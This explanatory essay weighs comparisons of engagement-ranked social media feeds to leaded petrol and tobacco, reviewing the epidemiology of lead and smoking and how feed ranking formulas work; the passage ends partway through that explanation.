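# Algorithmic content feeds compared with leaded petrol and tobacco as public-health harms: the case and its weak points

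## What the comparison with leaded petrol and tobacco claims

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media platform shows users when they open the app. Twitter and Instagram began with chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now fill the feed using a recommendation system, which is software that scores each candidate post for the particular user and puts the highest scores at the top. The score depends mainly on how much engagement the system predicts the post will get from that user, and ordering a feed this way is called engagement ranking. Engagement means anything measurable that users do with a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch. *Social media for public health*, an article on the benefits and harms of these platforms, reports that Facebook, for example, amplifies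 posts that attract more likes and comments, and that these posts tend to be controversial or to resonate strongly. Amplification means how much more people see a post under one ranking than under a stated alternative, usually the chronological feed.

Doctors, officials, lawyers and writers have compared algorithmic content feeds with tobacco and leaded petrol, two products that harmed whole populations for decades before governments acted. Leaded petrol contained a lead compound that refiners added to stop engines knocking. The comparison appeals partly because regulation worked in both cases, cutting smoking and taking the lead out of petrol. But the people who make the comparison do not all mean the same thing by it.

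### The comparison as its makers put it

Ashwin Vasan made the most sweeping version of the comparison while serving as New York City's health commissioner. In a 2023 opinion piece, Vasan wrote that the effects of social media "can be just as damaging as tobacco, lead paint, or air pollution", and that health officials should respond with the tools they had used against those toxins: education, harm reduction and sometimes litigation and regulation. Mike Masnick, who quoted the piece in Techdirt's *No, Social Media Is Not The Same Thing As Lead Paint* (2023), objected that speech is not a toxin. In November 2023, in an interview published as The Star's *Digital toxin?* (2023), Vasan asked why officials could not treat "this digital toxin" with the methods they knew from tobacco and lead. In January 2024 Vasan issued a health advisory that named unfettered access to social media a public health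 hazard. The next month, according to New York City's *Mayor Adams Announces Lawsuit Against Social Media Companies* (2024), the city sued the companies behind TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and YouTube. The hazard label had little force. New York law does not define it, and Gothamist's *Mayor Adams says social media is a ‘public health crisis hazard’* (2024) reported that no new rules had followed.

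It is hard to tell which part of social media is supposed to be the toxin. Lead is an element that a laboratory can measure in a child's blood. In the Framework for Action that Vasan signed with Mayor Eric Adams, New York City called the platforms themselves a digital toxin but conceded that not all social media use is harmful. It blamed "recurring toxic exposures" on a mixture of unsafe design, unfettered access and content, and young users without the right education and support. The framework's definition of social media, taken from a bill then before Congress, covers platforms that mainly provide a community forum for user-generated content. It does not require ranking, so a site with a purely chronological feed would qualify. The city was more specific in its lawsuit, where it alleged that the companies use algorithms to build feeds that keep users on the platform longer and encourage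 compulsive use. It also complained of the craving for "likes" and of read receipts, both of which would remain if feeds returned to chronological order.

The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco*, an essay by a plaintiff's attorney, is more exact about the mechanism. The attorney argues that tobacco companies did their damage by selling cigarettes too cheaply, not by overcharging, because the price left out two kinds of harm. An externality is a harm to people other than the buyer or user, such as a colleague who breathes the smoke. An internality is a harm that users do to their later selves through poor self-control or foresight, as when a smoker means to quit but buys another packet. The attorney finds both in social media, citing experiments in which people were happier when researchers paid them to stay away, and a study in which TikTok and Instagram made non-users much worse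 off, so that many people stay on for fear of missing out even though they would rather not.

On this account, the harm comes from recommendation systems that learn by trial and error to maximise time spent in the app, much as programs learned chess. The attorney would therefore narrow the legal immunity of platforms that promote posts in this way, but leave reverse-chronological feeds, message boards and group chats alone. Fear of missing out is weak evidence against these systems in particular, because it arises from everyone else being on the app and would arise on a chronological app too. The essay's author is also more tentative about society than about the individual user, writing that the modern internet "perhaps makes us hate each other" and calling the evidence of damage to whole societies preliminary.

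In *Google, X and Facebook Are Modern-Day Tobacco Companies*, a 2025 opinion essay in Scientific American, David Robert Grimes, a scientist who writes about disinformation, compares the firms' conduct more than their products. Grimes recalls that cigarette makers knew their product was harmful and addictive long before the public did, and spent decades obstructing regulation. A tobacco company memo from the 1960s summed up the strategy as "doubt is our product". Grimes argues that the platforms have behaved in the same way, knowing from their own metrics that posts which provoke outrage and disgust spread furthest, true or false, and earn the most. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed in 2021 that the company had tools to curb disinformation, and Grimes writes that its leaders weakened them for profit. Grimes also likens Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to the tobacco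 executives for later telling Congress that existing research had not shown a causal link between social media use and worse mental health in the young.

Zuckerberg's sentence does resemble the tobacco executives' denials, but the resemblance proves less than Grimes suggests. The executives' claim that nobody had shown smoking to cause cancer was false, whereas the truth of Zuckerberg's sentence depends on the state of the research. Most of the harms in the essay come from false or hateful posts: the incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar, the rumours behind the 2024 riots in Britain, and a TikTok video recommending bleach enemas. Grimes attributes the spread of such posts to ranking by engagement, but the essay does not estimate how far they would have spread without it.

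In *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (April 2026), Greg Wilson, a software developer and teacher, compares feeds optimised for engagement to leaded petrol. He observes that engineers learn to think about failures they can trace, such as the faulty valve behind a boiler explosion, while the worst industrial damage has been slow, cumulative and hard to attribute to anyone. Leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children, yet "no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury". Wilson says that feeds likewise produce radicalisation and depression as a by-product, although no single recommendation causes a school shooting. Thomas Krendl Gilbert had also compared platforms to polluters. According to CHAI's *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem* (2022), he held that even perfect moderation of posts would miss much of the harm, and that regulators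 should treat platforms as potential polluters and measure their effects on populations directly.

Wilson's argument explains how a large harm could escape notice, but it doesn't establish that feeds cause one. If no single exposure has a noticeable effect, no individual user can tell a feed that does enormous diffuse damage from one that does none. Only statistics on many people can distinguish them, and such statistics exist for lead. The choice of examples is also a little awkward, because a school shooting is the rare, dramatic kind of event that Wilson contrasts with pollution. A slight rise in hostility or low mood across millions of people would be more comparable to the loss of a few IQ points.

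### Why it matters which product one picks

Wilson groups cigarettes with petrol because no particular cigarette accounts for a particular cancer either. Otherwise, the two are quite different models. Tobacco is habit-forming and mostly harms the person who uses it. Lead was a petrol additive that harmed everyone in small doses, including people who never owned a car.

If feeds are like cigarettes, a heavy user who quits should feel better, and researchers can look for the harm with a deactivation experiment, in which they pay some users to leave a platform for a time. If feeds are more like leaded petrol, a person who quits alone still lives among neighbours, colleagues and voters whose feeds have made them angrier, just as a cyclist still breathed the exhaust from other people's cars. Quitting might then do that person almost no measurable good even if the total harm were huge, and the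 harm would show only in comparisons between whole communities or between periods.

The remedies differ too. Refiners took the lead out of petrol, and people went on driving. Nobody found an equivalent way to make cigarettes safe, so governments relied on warnings, taxes, age limits and bans on smoking indoors. People who compare feeds to leaded petrol will therefore want to change the ranking and keep the app, while those who compare them to cigarettes may well want to keep children off the app altogether.

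Depression in a teenager who cannot stop scrolling looks more like the tobacco case because the harm falls on the user, while political hostility looks more like the petrol case because a bitterly divided electorate also chooses the government of people who have never opened TikTok. The two categories overlap, since second-hand smoke harms bystanders and Vasan's list groups tobacco with lead paint and air pollution. Still, evidence for one kind of harm is often not evidence for the other, and people often switch between the two in public debate without saying so.

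### What the British doctors wrote

On 26 May 2026, headlines in Britain attributed the comparison to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, in a form the Academy had not written. The Academy is the umbrella body for the colleges that represent medical specialties. News organisations were reporting on its 50-page submission to a government consultation on children's lives online, which closed that day and included a ban on social media for under-16s among its options.

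*Senior doctors didn't say social media was as bad for children as smoking*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, lists the four places where the Academy mentioned smoking. In the most quoted, the Academy wrote that unfettered exposure to technology "ranks alongside smoking and wearing seatbelts in cars", but only as "a unifying force for the medical profession". Elsewhere it recalled that some people in the 1960s and 1970s had dismissed the evidence on smoking and seatbelts as mere correlation, and it asserted "an overwhelming consensus that excessive screen time can harm children". It complained that doctors lack the data on patients' technology use that they have on alcohol, smoking or exercise. It also said that the causal mechanism for smoking and seatbelts had been "hiding in plain sight" while the population was being harmed.

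None of these passages ranks the two harms, though much of the press reported that they did. The agency story published as Reuters' *Social media as bad for children as smoking, British doctors say* (2026) opened by placing social media alongside smoking "as a danger to children", and gave the Academy's own sentence, with its reference to a unifying force, two paragraphs later. Sophie Wingate (2026) of the *Independent* quoted the words "ranks alongside smoking" and completed the sentence by referring to a threat to young people's health. The Press Association's Murphy-Johns (2026), in *Doctors should ‘routinely ask’ young patients about social media use*, called the dangers comparable to smoking and to not wearing a seatbelt. A more careful story from the news agency AFP, published as The Star's *UK medics* (2026), said that doctors had compared the growing alarm about social media with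 past experience of smoking, and added that scientists at large had no consensus that screen time overall harms children.

Full Fact concluded that the Academy had compared how the profession reacted to the two things, not how harmful they are. The Academy confirmed this. The *Independent* corrected its article, Sky News said its journalists would keep the distinction in mind, and the BBC had separately replaced a headline along the lines of "as bad as smoking".

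Several newspapers similarly misreported a statistic from the same submission, saying that half of 454 doctors, at least once a week, treated a child whose distress or injury was linked to online content. The survey had asked how often doctors saw a young patient whose condition they suspected "could be linked to exposure to screens and devices". Any doctor could choose to answer, and the replies were not weighted to represent the profession, so the figure reflects the suspicions of those who chose to respond. The figure of 132 doctors in some stories came from a separate Royal College of General Practitioners study of GPs.

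The correction is right about the harm, but the Academy's comparison with tobacco went beyond the mood of the profession. In a news story that Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpted for a health information network, the *BMJ* paraphrased the Academy's chair, Jeanette Dickson, as calling young people's social media use a public health emergency akin to smoking. It also quoted her directly: "Big tech, like tobacco, are hiding behind causal evidence". Dickson was therefore comparing the industries, while the submission compared the states of knowledge, with doctors seeing harm in their clinics before anyone had proved the cause. According to GMX's *Senior UK doctors warn about screen time harming children* (2026), the Academy acknowledged that there is little causal evidence so far. Smoking is an encouraging precedent for acting on suspicion because the suspicion turned out to be correct, but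 a fair test of the policy would also count the times doctors agreed and were wrong.

### Industry conduct as the parallel

Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), the British anti-smoking charity, addressed the comparison in *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), published a week after the Academy's submission. ASH noted that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users. It wrote that "harm is not a competition" and that setting other harms against that figure oversimplifies two very different problems. ASH sees the useful parallel in how governments respond when evidence of harm conflicts with powerful commercial interests. It argues that technology firms lobby to preserve the status quo as cigarette makers did, and that smoking fell because governments forced change on an industry that would not have changed by itself.

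ASH likewise interpreted recent remarks by politicians as comparisons of the two industries' tactics. One of these remarks was by Wes Streeting, who had just resigned as Britain's health secretary. Streeting was partly comparing tactics, but in the statement carried by Gibraltar Chronicle's *Medical leaders liken social media to tobacco as pressure grows*, he also called social media "extremely addictive" and "bad for our health", which are claims about the product.

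Public health researchers describe the industry version of the comparison with the term "commercial determinant of health", meaning a way in which companies' products and practices shape people's health. Zenone, Kenworthy and Maani (2022), in *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*, applied the term to the platforms, objecting that others too often attribute the harms to users' decisions. The Faculty of Public Health (2026), a British professional body, adopted the same frame in its reply to the consultation. By October the comparison had shifted again. Fox (2026), in *Manosphere*, reported on academics who want governments to tackle the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities built around male grievance, much as they tackled the tobacco industry. This version compares cigarettes to a body of content and the people who sell it, not to any particular ranking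 method.

The industry parallel is the easiest form of the comparison to defend, partly because it is the most modest claim. Companies lobby against regulation whether or not their products are dangerous. Lobbying by a harmless industry would be a nuisance, whereas the tobacco companies' conduct was a scandal because their product killed so many people. ASH's lesson about self-regulation is sound, but it applies only once someone has established the harm by other means.

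### Five claims inside one comparison

Taken in full, the comparison makes five separate claims about feeds.

1. Engagement ranking is a separable ingredient, distinct from the posts, the users and the rest of the app.
2. That ingredient causes harm, above all political polarisation and ill-being, and does not merely accompany it.
3. The harm is large when added up over everyone it reaches.
4. The makers knew about it and carried on.
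5. Platforms can remove the ingredient at a tolerable cost, and the harm would then fall.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Some of the keenest supporters of regulation reject the idea of a separable ingredient. Leanda Barrington-Leach of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation told the Press Association that "the issue is not a single product or setting" but business models and design choices as a whole. On causation, Chen Shen, first author of a 2026 study that followed schoolchildren in their early teens, warned against reading the results like the direct link between smoking and lung cancer. Shen, quoted in Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety*, suspected that lost sleep caused most of the harm. What the makers knew affects blame and damages in court, but not how much harm there is,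 since a firm can write incriminating memos about a small effect and be unaware of a large one.

The two comparisons also depend on different claims. The petrol comparison needs feeds to have a separable harmful ingredient and a workable way to remove it, because removing the additive was the whole remedy for leaded petrol. It also depends heavily on the total harm being large, because each dose is so small. The tobacco comparison could hold without a separable ingredient or a way to remove it, because nobody ever made cigarettes safe by taking one thing out of them. It needs feeds to cause harm to users and, in the version that Grimes and ASH prefer, companies to have behaved badly about that harm.

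### How researchers measure the effects

Research on feeds and polarisation more often concerns affective polarisation than growing disagreement about policy. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who gives her own party 75 degrees and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. If a month with a different feed reduces the gap to 53, her affective polarisation has fallen by two degrees.

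A result in degrees can't be compared directly with a change in happiness or anxiety, which are measured on different scales. Researchers therefore convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies among people. If voters' thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 degrees, an experiment that narrows the average gap by three degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD. That is small for any one person, equivalent to moving from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile.

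A small shift can matter if it affects everybody, and the petrol comparison depends on this. If scores on a scale of distress follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people score more than two standard deviations (SDs) above the average. If the whole population moves up by 0.1 SD, about 2.9 per cent score above the same mark. In a population of ten million, that is some 60,000 more people in serious distress, though hardly anyone would have noticed a change in themselves. The calculation holds only if the shift is real and general, and an effect this small is easy to confuse with noise or with some other difference between the people studied.

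Unhappy people may scroll more because they are unhappy, so a survey that finds heavy users to be miserable cannot show which came first. The best protection against this confusion is a randomised experiment, in which volunteers are assigned by chance either to use a chronological feed for three months or to keep engagement ranking. With a few thousand volunteers, the two groups will start out nearly alike in mood, politics and everything else, so a clear difference between them at the end can be attributed to the ranking. A deactivation experiment also randomises, but it removes the entire app, including friends' messages, and so cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. Both designs change the feeds of a few thousand people in a country of millions. They are well suited to finding harm to individual users, like the harm a cigarette does to its smoker, but may miss most of the harm that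 reaches people through a shared environment, as lead from petrol did through the air.

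## How leaded petrol and tobacco were shown to cause harm

Researchers can run randomised experiments on feeds, but they could not randomly assign infants to breathe lead or young men to smoke for forty years. They proved that lead and cigarettes cause harm by comparing people whose exposure already differed, and then spending decades ruling out other explanations.

### From the engine to the child's blood

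Knock is a fault in petrol engines in which some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes by itself instead of burning outwards from the spark. It wastes power and can damage the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knock. The lead left through the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed as dust.

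The lead additive in petrol first killed workers who made it. In October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey after bouts of delirium, and dozens more fell ill. Sales stopped in 1925 while the Surgeon General, the chief US public health officer, investigated. The newsletter article *Did leaded gasoline cause a huge spike in crime?* quotes Frank Howard, a vice-president of the company that sold the additive, calling it "a gift of God". Experts examined drivers and garage workers and saw no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. But the dead men had handled the concentrated liquid, and a few months of examining adults could not reveal a slow effect of exhaust on children.

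Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring traces of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that doctors had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones, and that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times as much as they would have in an unpolluted world. Greenland snow later supported his argument, because layers from before industry held far less lead than recent ones. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives a similar figure for children, putting 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood (μg/dL), for years the official level of concern, at about a hundred times the estimated pre-industrial level. This helps to explain why doctors noticed so little, since they were comparing patients with other people who had also absorbed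 lead.

Leaded petrol accounted for at least 90 per cent of human exposure to lead in the 20th century, according to a United Nations figure cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The timeline in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* includes New Zealand research from 1988 that linked raised lead levels in children to living near busy roads, and a 1991 review that linked lead in house dust to the volume of passing cars.

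The best evidence came when lead was removed from petrol. American regulators began to phase it down in 1973 (Horn-Muller, 2024, *This is what you need to know about lead and your health*). A national survey found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely in step with the amount of lead refiners used. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports that average blood lead in developed countries was about 3 μg/dL by 2004.

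### From the blood to the brain

Lead damages the brain partly because it mimics calcium, which nerve cells need to signal to one another. Children are more exposed than adults because they put their hands in their mouths and absorb 40 to 50 per cent of the lead in their food, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in adults, according to *Cognitive Impairment Induced by Lead Exposure during Lifespan*. Doctors had long known that high doses could cause convulsions and death. It was much harder to establish whether lead harmed children who had no symptoms, partly because a blood test reflects only recent exposure. *The association between lead exposure and crime* (Talayero, Robbins and colleagues, 2023) puts the half-life of lead in blood at roughly 36 days, whereas bone and teeth hold it for years.

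Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, collected children's baby teeth. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported on first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. Children with the most lead in their teeth scored about four IQ points below those with the least, after the researchers adjusted for family background. Teachers who did not know the lead levels rated pupils as more distractible at each higher level of tooth lead. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) credits this study with establishing that lead harms children who show no symptoms.

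The standard estimate of the size of the loss comes from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*. They pooled seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until the age of 5 to 10. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how stimulating the home was. The adjustment mattered a great deal, since it removed about two-fifths of the raw association between lead and IQ. What remained fitted a logarithmic curve:

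IQ points lost ≈ 2.7 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

On this curve, each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 μg/dL or from 10 to 20, so the first few micrograms do the most damage. IQ falls by 3.9 points as blood lead rises from 2.4 to 10 μg/dL, by another 1.9 from 10 to 20, and by only 1.1 more from 20 to 30. The total loss is 6.9 points, nearly half a standard deviation on a test with the usual SD of 15. Lanphear and colleagues found no threshold below which lead was harmless.

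Claire Ernhart, one of the original collaborators, objected that only one of the four measures of blood lead showed a significant association among the children with the lowest levels. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that everyone, including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to concentrate on whichever measure predicted IQ best. Agreeing on the rule beforehand is better than choosing a measure afterwards, but picking the best predictor still tends to make the association look stronger. The criticism weakens the evidence for the shape of the curve more than the evidence that lead causes harm. All four measures gave losses of between 4 and 7 IQ points across the full range of blood lead, but the steep slope at the lowest levels depends on 103 children whose blood lead never reached 7.5 μg/dL, 69 of them from Rochester, New York.

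Later researchers found situations closer to an experiment. The American motor-racing organisations NASCAR and ARCA switched to unleaded fuel in 2007, and a study described by Ohio State (2025) used the switch to link cumulative lead exposure to lower achievement in elementary school. Higney (2023), in *Life Unleaded*, compared siblings before and after Glasgow treated its water to reduce lead. Schooling improved where lead pipes were common but did not change where they were rare. Higney concluded that the largest gains come where lead is highest. This is hard to reconcile with Lanphear's curve, though there was also less lead to remove where lead pipes were rare. Nearly fifty years after Needleman's tooth study, researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve, but few dispute that more lead does more harm.

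### Cigarettes and lung cancer

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others thought it was real and mainly suspected polluted air (including car exhaust and dust from tarred roads) or tobacco. German researchers had already compared the smoking histories of cancer patients and healthy people in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists took little notice until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

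Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. A smoker was anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Among the men, 2 of the 649 cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients. For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. Doll and Hill also estimated that risk rose from 6 times a non-smoker's at about three cigarettes a day to 65 times at about sixty, though they admitted that the assumptions behind these estimates were speculative.

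The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 interviewees whom doctors had wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer. If the interviewers had been biased, these people's recorded smoking habits would have looked like those of the real lung cancer patients, but they looked like everyone else's. Doll and Hill could not explain why patients who said they inhaled were at no greater risk than those who said they did not, but they reported this result and still concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease.

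For their second study, they wrote to 59,600 British doctors in 1951, and 34,439 men gave full details of their smoking, according to *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*. This was a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then waits to see who falls ill, so it does not depend on sick people's memories. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) gave the results after fifty years.

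| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Multiple of the rate in lifelong non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smoker | 68.8 | 4 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 8 |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 14 |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 25 |

The death rate from a group of 13 other cancers, including melanoma and several lymphomas, was 65.9 in non-smokers and 62.6 in current cigarette smokers. Smoking was therefore not simply a marker of men who were prone to cancer.

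By 1964, when a committee advising the US Surgeon General published its report on smoking, other teams had repeated the work many times. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a later historical study, gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for the 25 case-control studies. For the seven cohort studies, it gives a combined death rate in smokers 10.8 times that of non-smokers. The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that found no excess deaths among the company's workers. The studies compared employees with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which employees smoked.

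### Bradford Hill's considerations

In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. The table applies them to leaded petrol and tobacco.

| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | Lead and children's IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Very | No, a few points |
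| Consistency: do different researchers and methods agree? | Yes, in dozens of studies | Yes; dropping any one of the seven cohorts barely moves the result |
| Specificity: does the exposure go with one particular outcome? | Largely | No; lead harms many organs, and IQ has many causes |
| Time order: did the exposure come first? | Yes, by decades | Yes, though the best predictor was the blood sample taken nearest the IQ test |
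| Dose-response: does more exposure go with more harm? | Yes, roughly in proportion | Yes, on a curve that flattens |
| Plausibility: is there a likely mechanism? | Smoke contains substances that cause cancer in animals | Lead imitates calcium |
| Coherence: does it fit the other known facts? | Men smoked more and died more | High doses visibly damage the brain |
| Experiment: does removing the exposure help? | Risk is lower in those who quit | Schooling improved after Glasgow's water treatment; animal trials agree |
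| Analogy: do similar things cause similar harm? | Soot gave chimney sweeps cancer | Other metals, such as mercury, damage the brain |

Hill denied that these nine points were rules. None was essential, and none could show on its own whether one thing caused another. He wanted people to ask whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect. Lecturers have taught the nine as a checklist ever since, and *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticises them for it.

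Strength came first on Hill's list because a strong association is harder to explain by some other cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that an inherited trait might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such a trait would have to explain. If smokers have ten times the lung cancer of non-smokers and smoking itself does nothing, the trait must be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A trait so closely tied to smoking ought to be easy to find, but nobody found one. Hill was more cautious about coronary thrombosis, where smokers' death rate was at most double that of non-smokers. Diet or lack of exercise could more easily account for a doubling, although Hill thought smoking was a cause there too.

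Lead had no such advantage. Poverty or a less stimulating home could easily produce a gap of a few IQ points, and the large effect of Lanphear's adjustments shows that confounding was a real concern. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children’s Learning*, pooled observational studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found 0.12 SD less learning for each unit on the logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.18 implied by Lanphear's curve. Lanphear and colleagues conceded that their own design could not prove cause and relied partly on experiments with rodents and monkeys, in which researchers can give lead to some animals and not to others. The association in children is modest and would not have been enough alone, but it agrees with a known mechanism and with those experiments, which makes the case against lead convincing.

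### The dispute over lead and crime

The claim that lead also drove crime is much less certain. The economist Rick Nevin noticed that American crime had risen and fallen about 23 years after children's exposure to lead did. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* reports that past exposure accounted for 46 to 90 per cent of the variation in crime rates in Nevin's analysis. The proposed explanation is reasonable, since lead impairs learning and self-control, and people who struggle with both are more likely to break the law. By 2017, the case had recently become much stronger, according to Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime*.

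Two matching curves are weak evidence, though, because any two quantities that each rise and fall once will line up if researchers can choose the delay between them. The pattern also does not hold everywhere, since total crime in Europe did not follow the American course.

Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022) combined 542 estimates from 24 studies in a meta-analysis, *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*. They found publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, so the literature overstated lead's effect on crime. In a January 2022 draft, they reported an average partial correlation of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.01 among studies that used some accident of policy or geography to imitate random assignment. The final version, which Higney included in a doctoral thesis, attributes 7 to 28 per cent of the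 fall in American homicide to the reduction in lead. That would be a major achievement for an environmental policy, but most of the fall would still be due to other causes.

The draft also showed larger effects in studies of whole areas than in studies of individuals. Studies that followed individuals have had mixed results. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* reports that among Cincinnati children tracked from before birth, each extra 5 μg/dL of lead in the blood at age six was associated with 1.5 times as many arrests for violence in early adulthood. But when researchers extended the follow-up to age 33, the association was no longer statistically significant. A Chicago study linked early lead exposure to antisocial behaviour but not to arrests. Talayero and colleagues, who reviewed 17 papers of this kind, warned of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of places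 is true of the people in them. High-lead districts may have more crime because they are poor, and the children who absorbed the most lead may not be the ones who offend. The gap between area and individual results could also be partly real. If one violent teenager draws in friends and provokes rivals, a study of individuals will miss some of the damage that a study of the district would pick up.

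The latest large review, *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior*, is a little more favourable to the hypothesis. Shaffer, Carlson and colleagues (2025) examined 43 studies of people and 37 of animals and judged it likely that lead causes antisocial behaviour, though they rated the evidence on aggression as slight. Lead is a poison with a known mechanism and a blood test, and researchers are confident that it lowers children's IQ, but they still disagree widely about how much it changed the murder rate. Claims that feeds have polarised whole countries are more like the claim about murder than the claim about IQ.

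### What made proof possible

The evidence against both leaded petrol and tobacco depended on a dose that researchers could measure. Doll and Hill recorded how many cigarettes people smoked, and Needleman measured the lead in children's teeth. Feeds have no equivalent measure. Hours on an app are easy to log, but an hour of football clips is hardly the same exposure as an hour of political abuse, and hours don't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the posts. A platform could measure dose better by recording how far its ranking changed what each user saw, but outsiders would need the company's data to use that measure.

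Smoking was also easier to link to lung cancer because the disease is so rare in non-smokers. Depression and political hostility were common long before feeds existed, and they rise and fall for many reasons. Feeds are closer to lead in this respect, since low IQ also has many causes. Lead researchers compensated with standardised tests and animal experiments, but animal experiments can't show whether feeds increase political hostility.

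Research on tobacco and lead succeeded with imperfect comparison groups. Doll (1953), in *Mortality from Lung Cancer among Non-smokers*, remarked that England would probably have no male non-smokers if the term meant someone who had never had a single cigarette, and that non-smokers also breathed other people's smoke. Light smokers and children with little lead exposure still differed enough from the rest to make comparison useful. Comparing social media users with people who avoid it today is risky because those who avoid it may be unusual in other ways. But a platform can switch off engagement ranking for randomly chosen users, which no refiner or cigarette maker could do with its product. This largely makes up for the lack of a good comparison group when the harm falls on the user, but helps much less with harm that spreads from users to everyone else.

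## How a feed ranked for engagement decides what people see

When a platform switches off engagement ranking for some users, it changes one stage of a longer process. The stages that gather posts, screen them and record how people react mostly continue. If feeds have a separable harmful ingredient, it should be somewhere in this process.

### From millions of posts to one screen

Every large platform has to select which posts to show each user. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on X, formerly Twitter, at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads only a few hundred.

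The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the selection process in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software first uses a quick, rough test to cut the available posts to a few hundred candidates. These come from accounts the user follows and, on most platforms, from strangers. A slower model then uses similar users' reactions to similar posts to estimate the probability that this user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it or take some other action. The system combines these probabilities into a single score for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

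Platforms filter posts at several points. They remove clearly illegal material, demote posts that come close to breaking their rules, and space out posts by the same author so that one author doesn't fill the screen. The app then shows the resulting feed and logs what the user does, including how long each video plays before they swipe it away. Engineers retrain the prediction model on these logs, and the process repeats.

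Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Early recommendation systems relied on ratings instead, but few people rated things, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. Earlier rankings also affect these records. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so the system has to estimate how much of a post's success came from its position.

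A feed ranked for engagement does not have to be programmed with the fact that anger attracts attention. If people similar to a user often reply to a certain kind of post, the predicted probability that the user will reply goes up, whether those people replied out of delight or fury.

### The formula and its weights

In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

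The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company usually choose the weights. That choice matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system is comparing a friend's holiday photo with an angry political post.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 15 and 30 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.115 |
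| Angry political post | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.10 |

With the first set of weights, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the angry post scores 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.24. With equal weights, the photo scores slightly higher than the angry post. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases.

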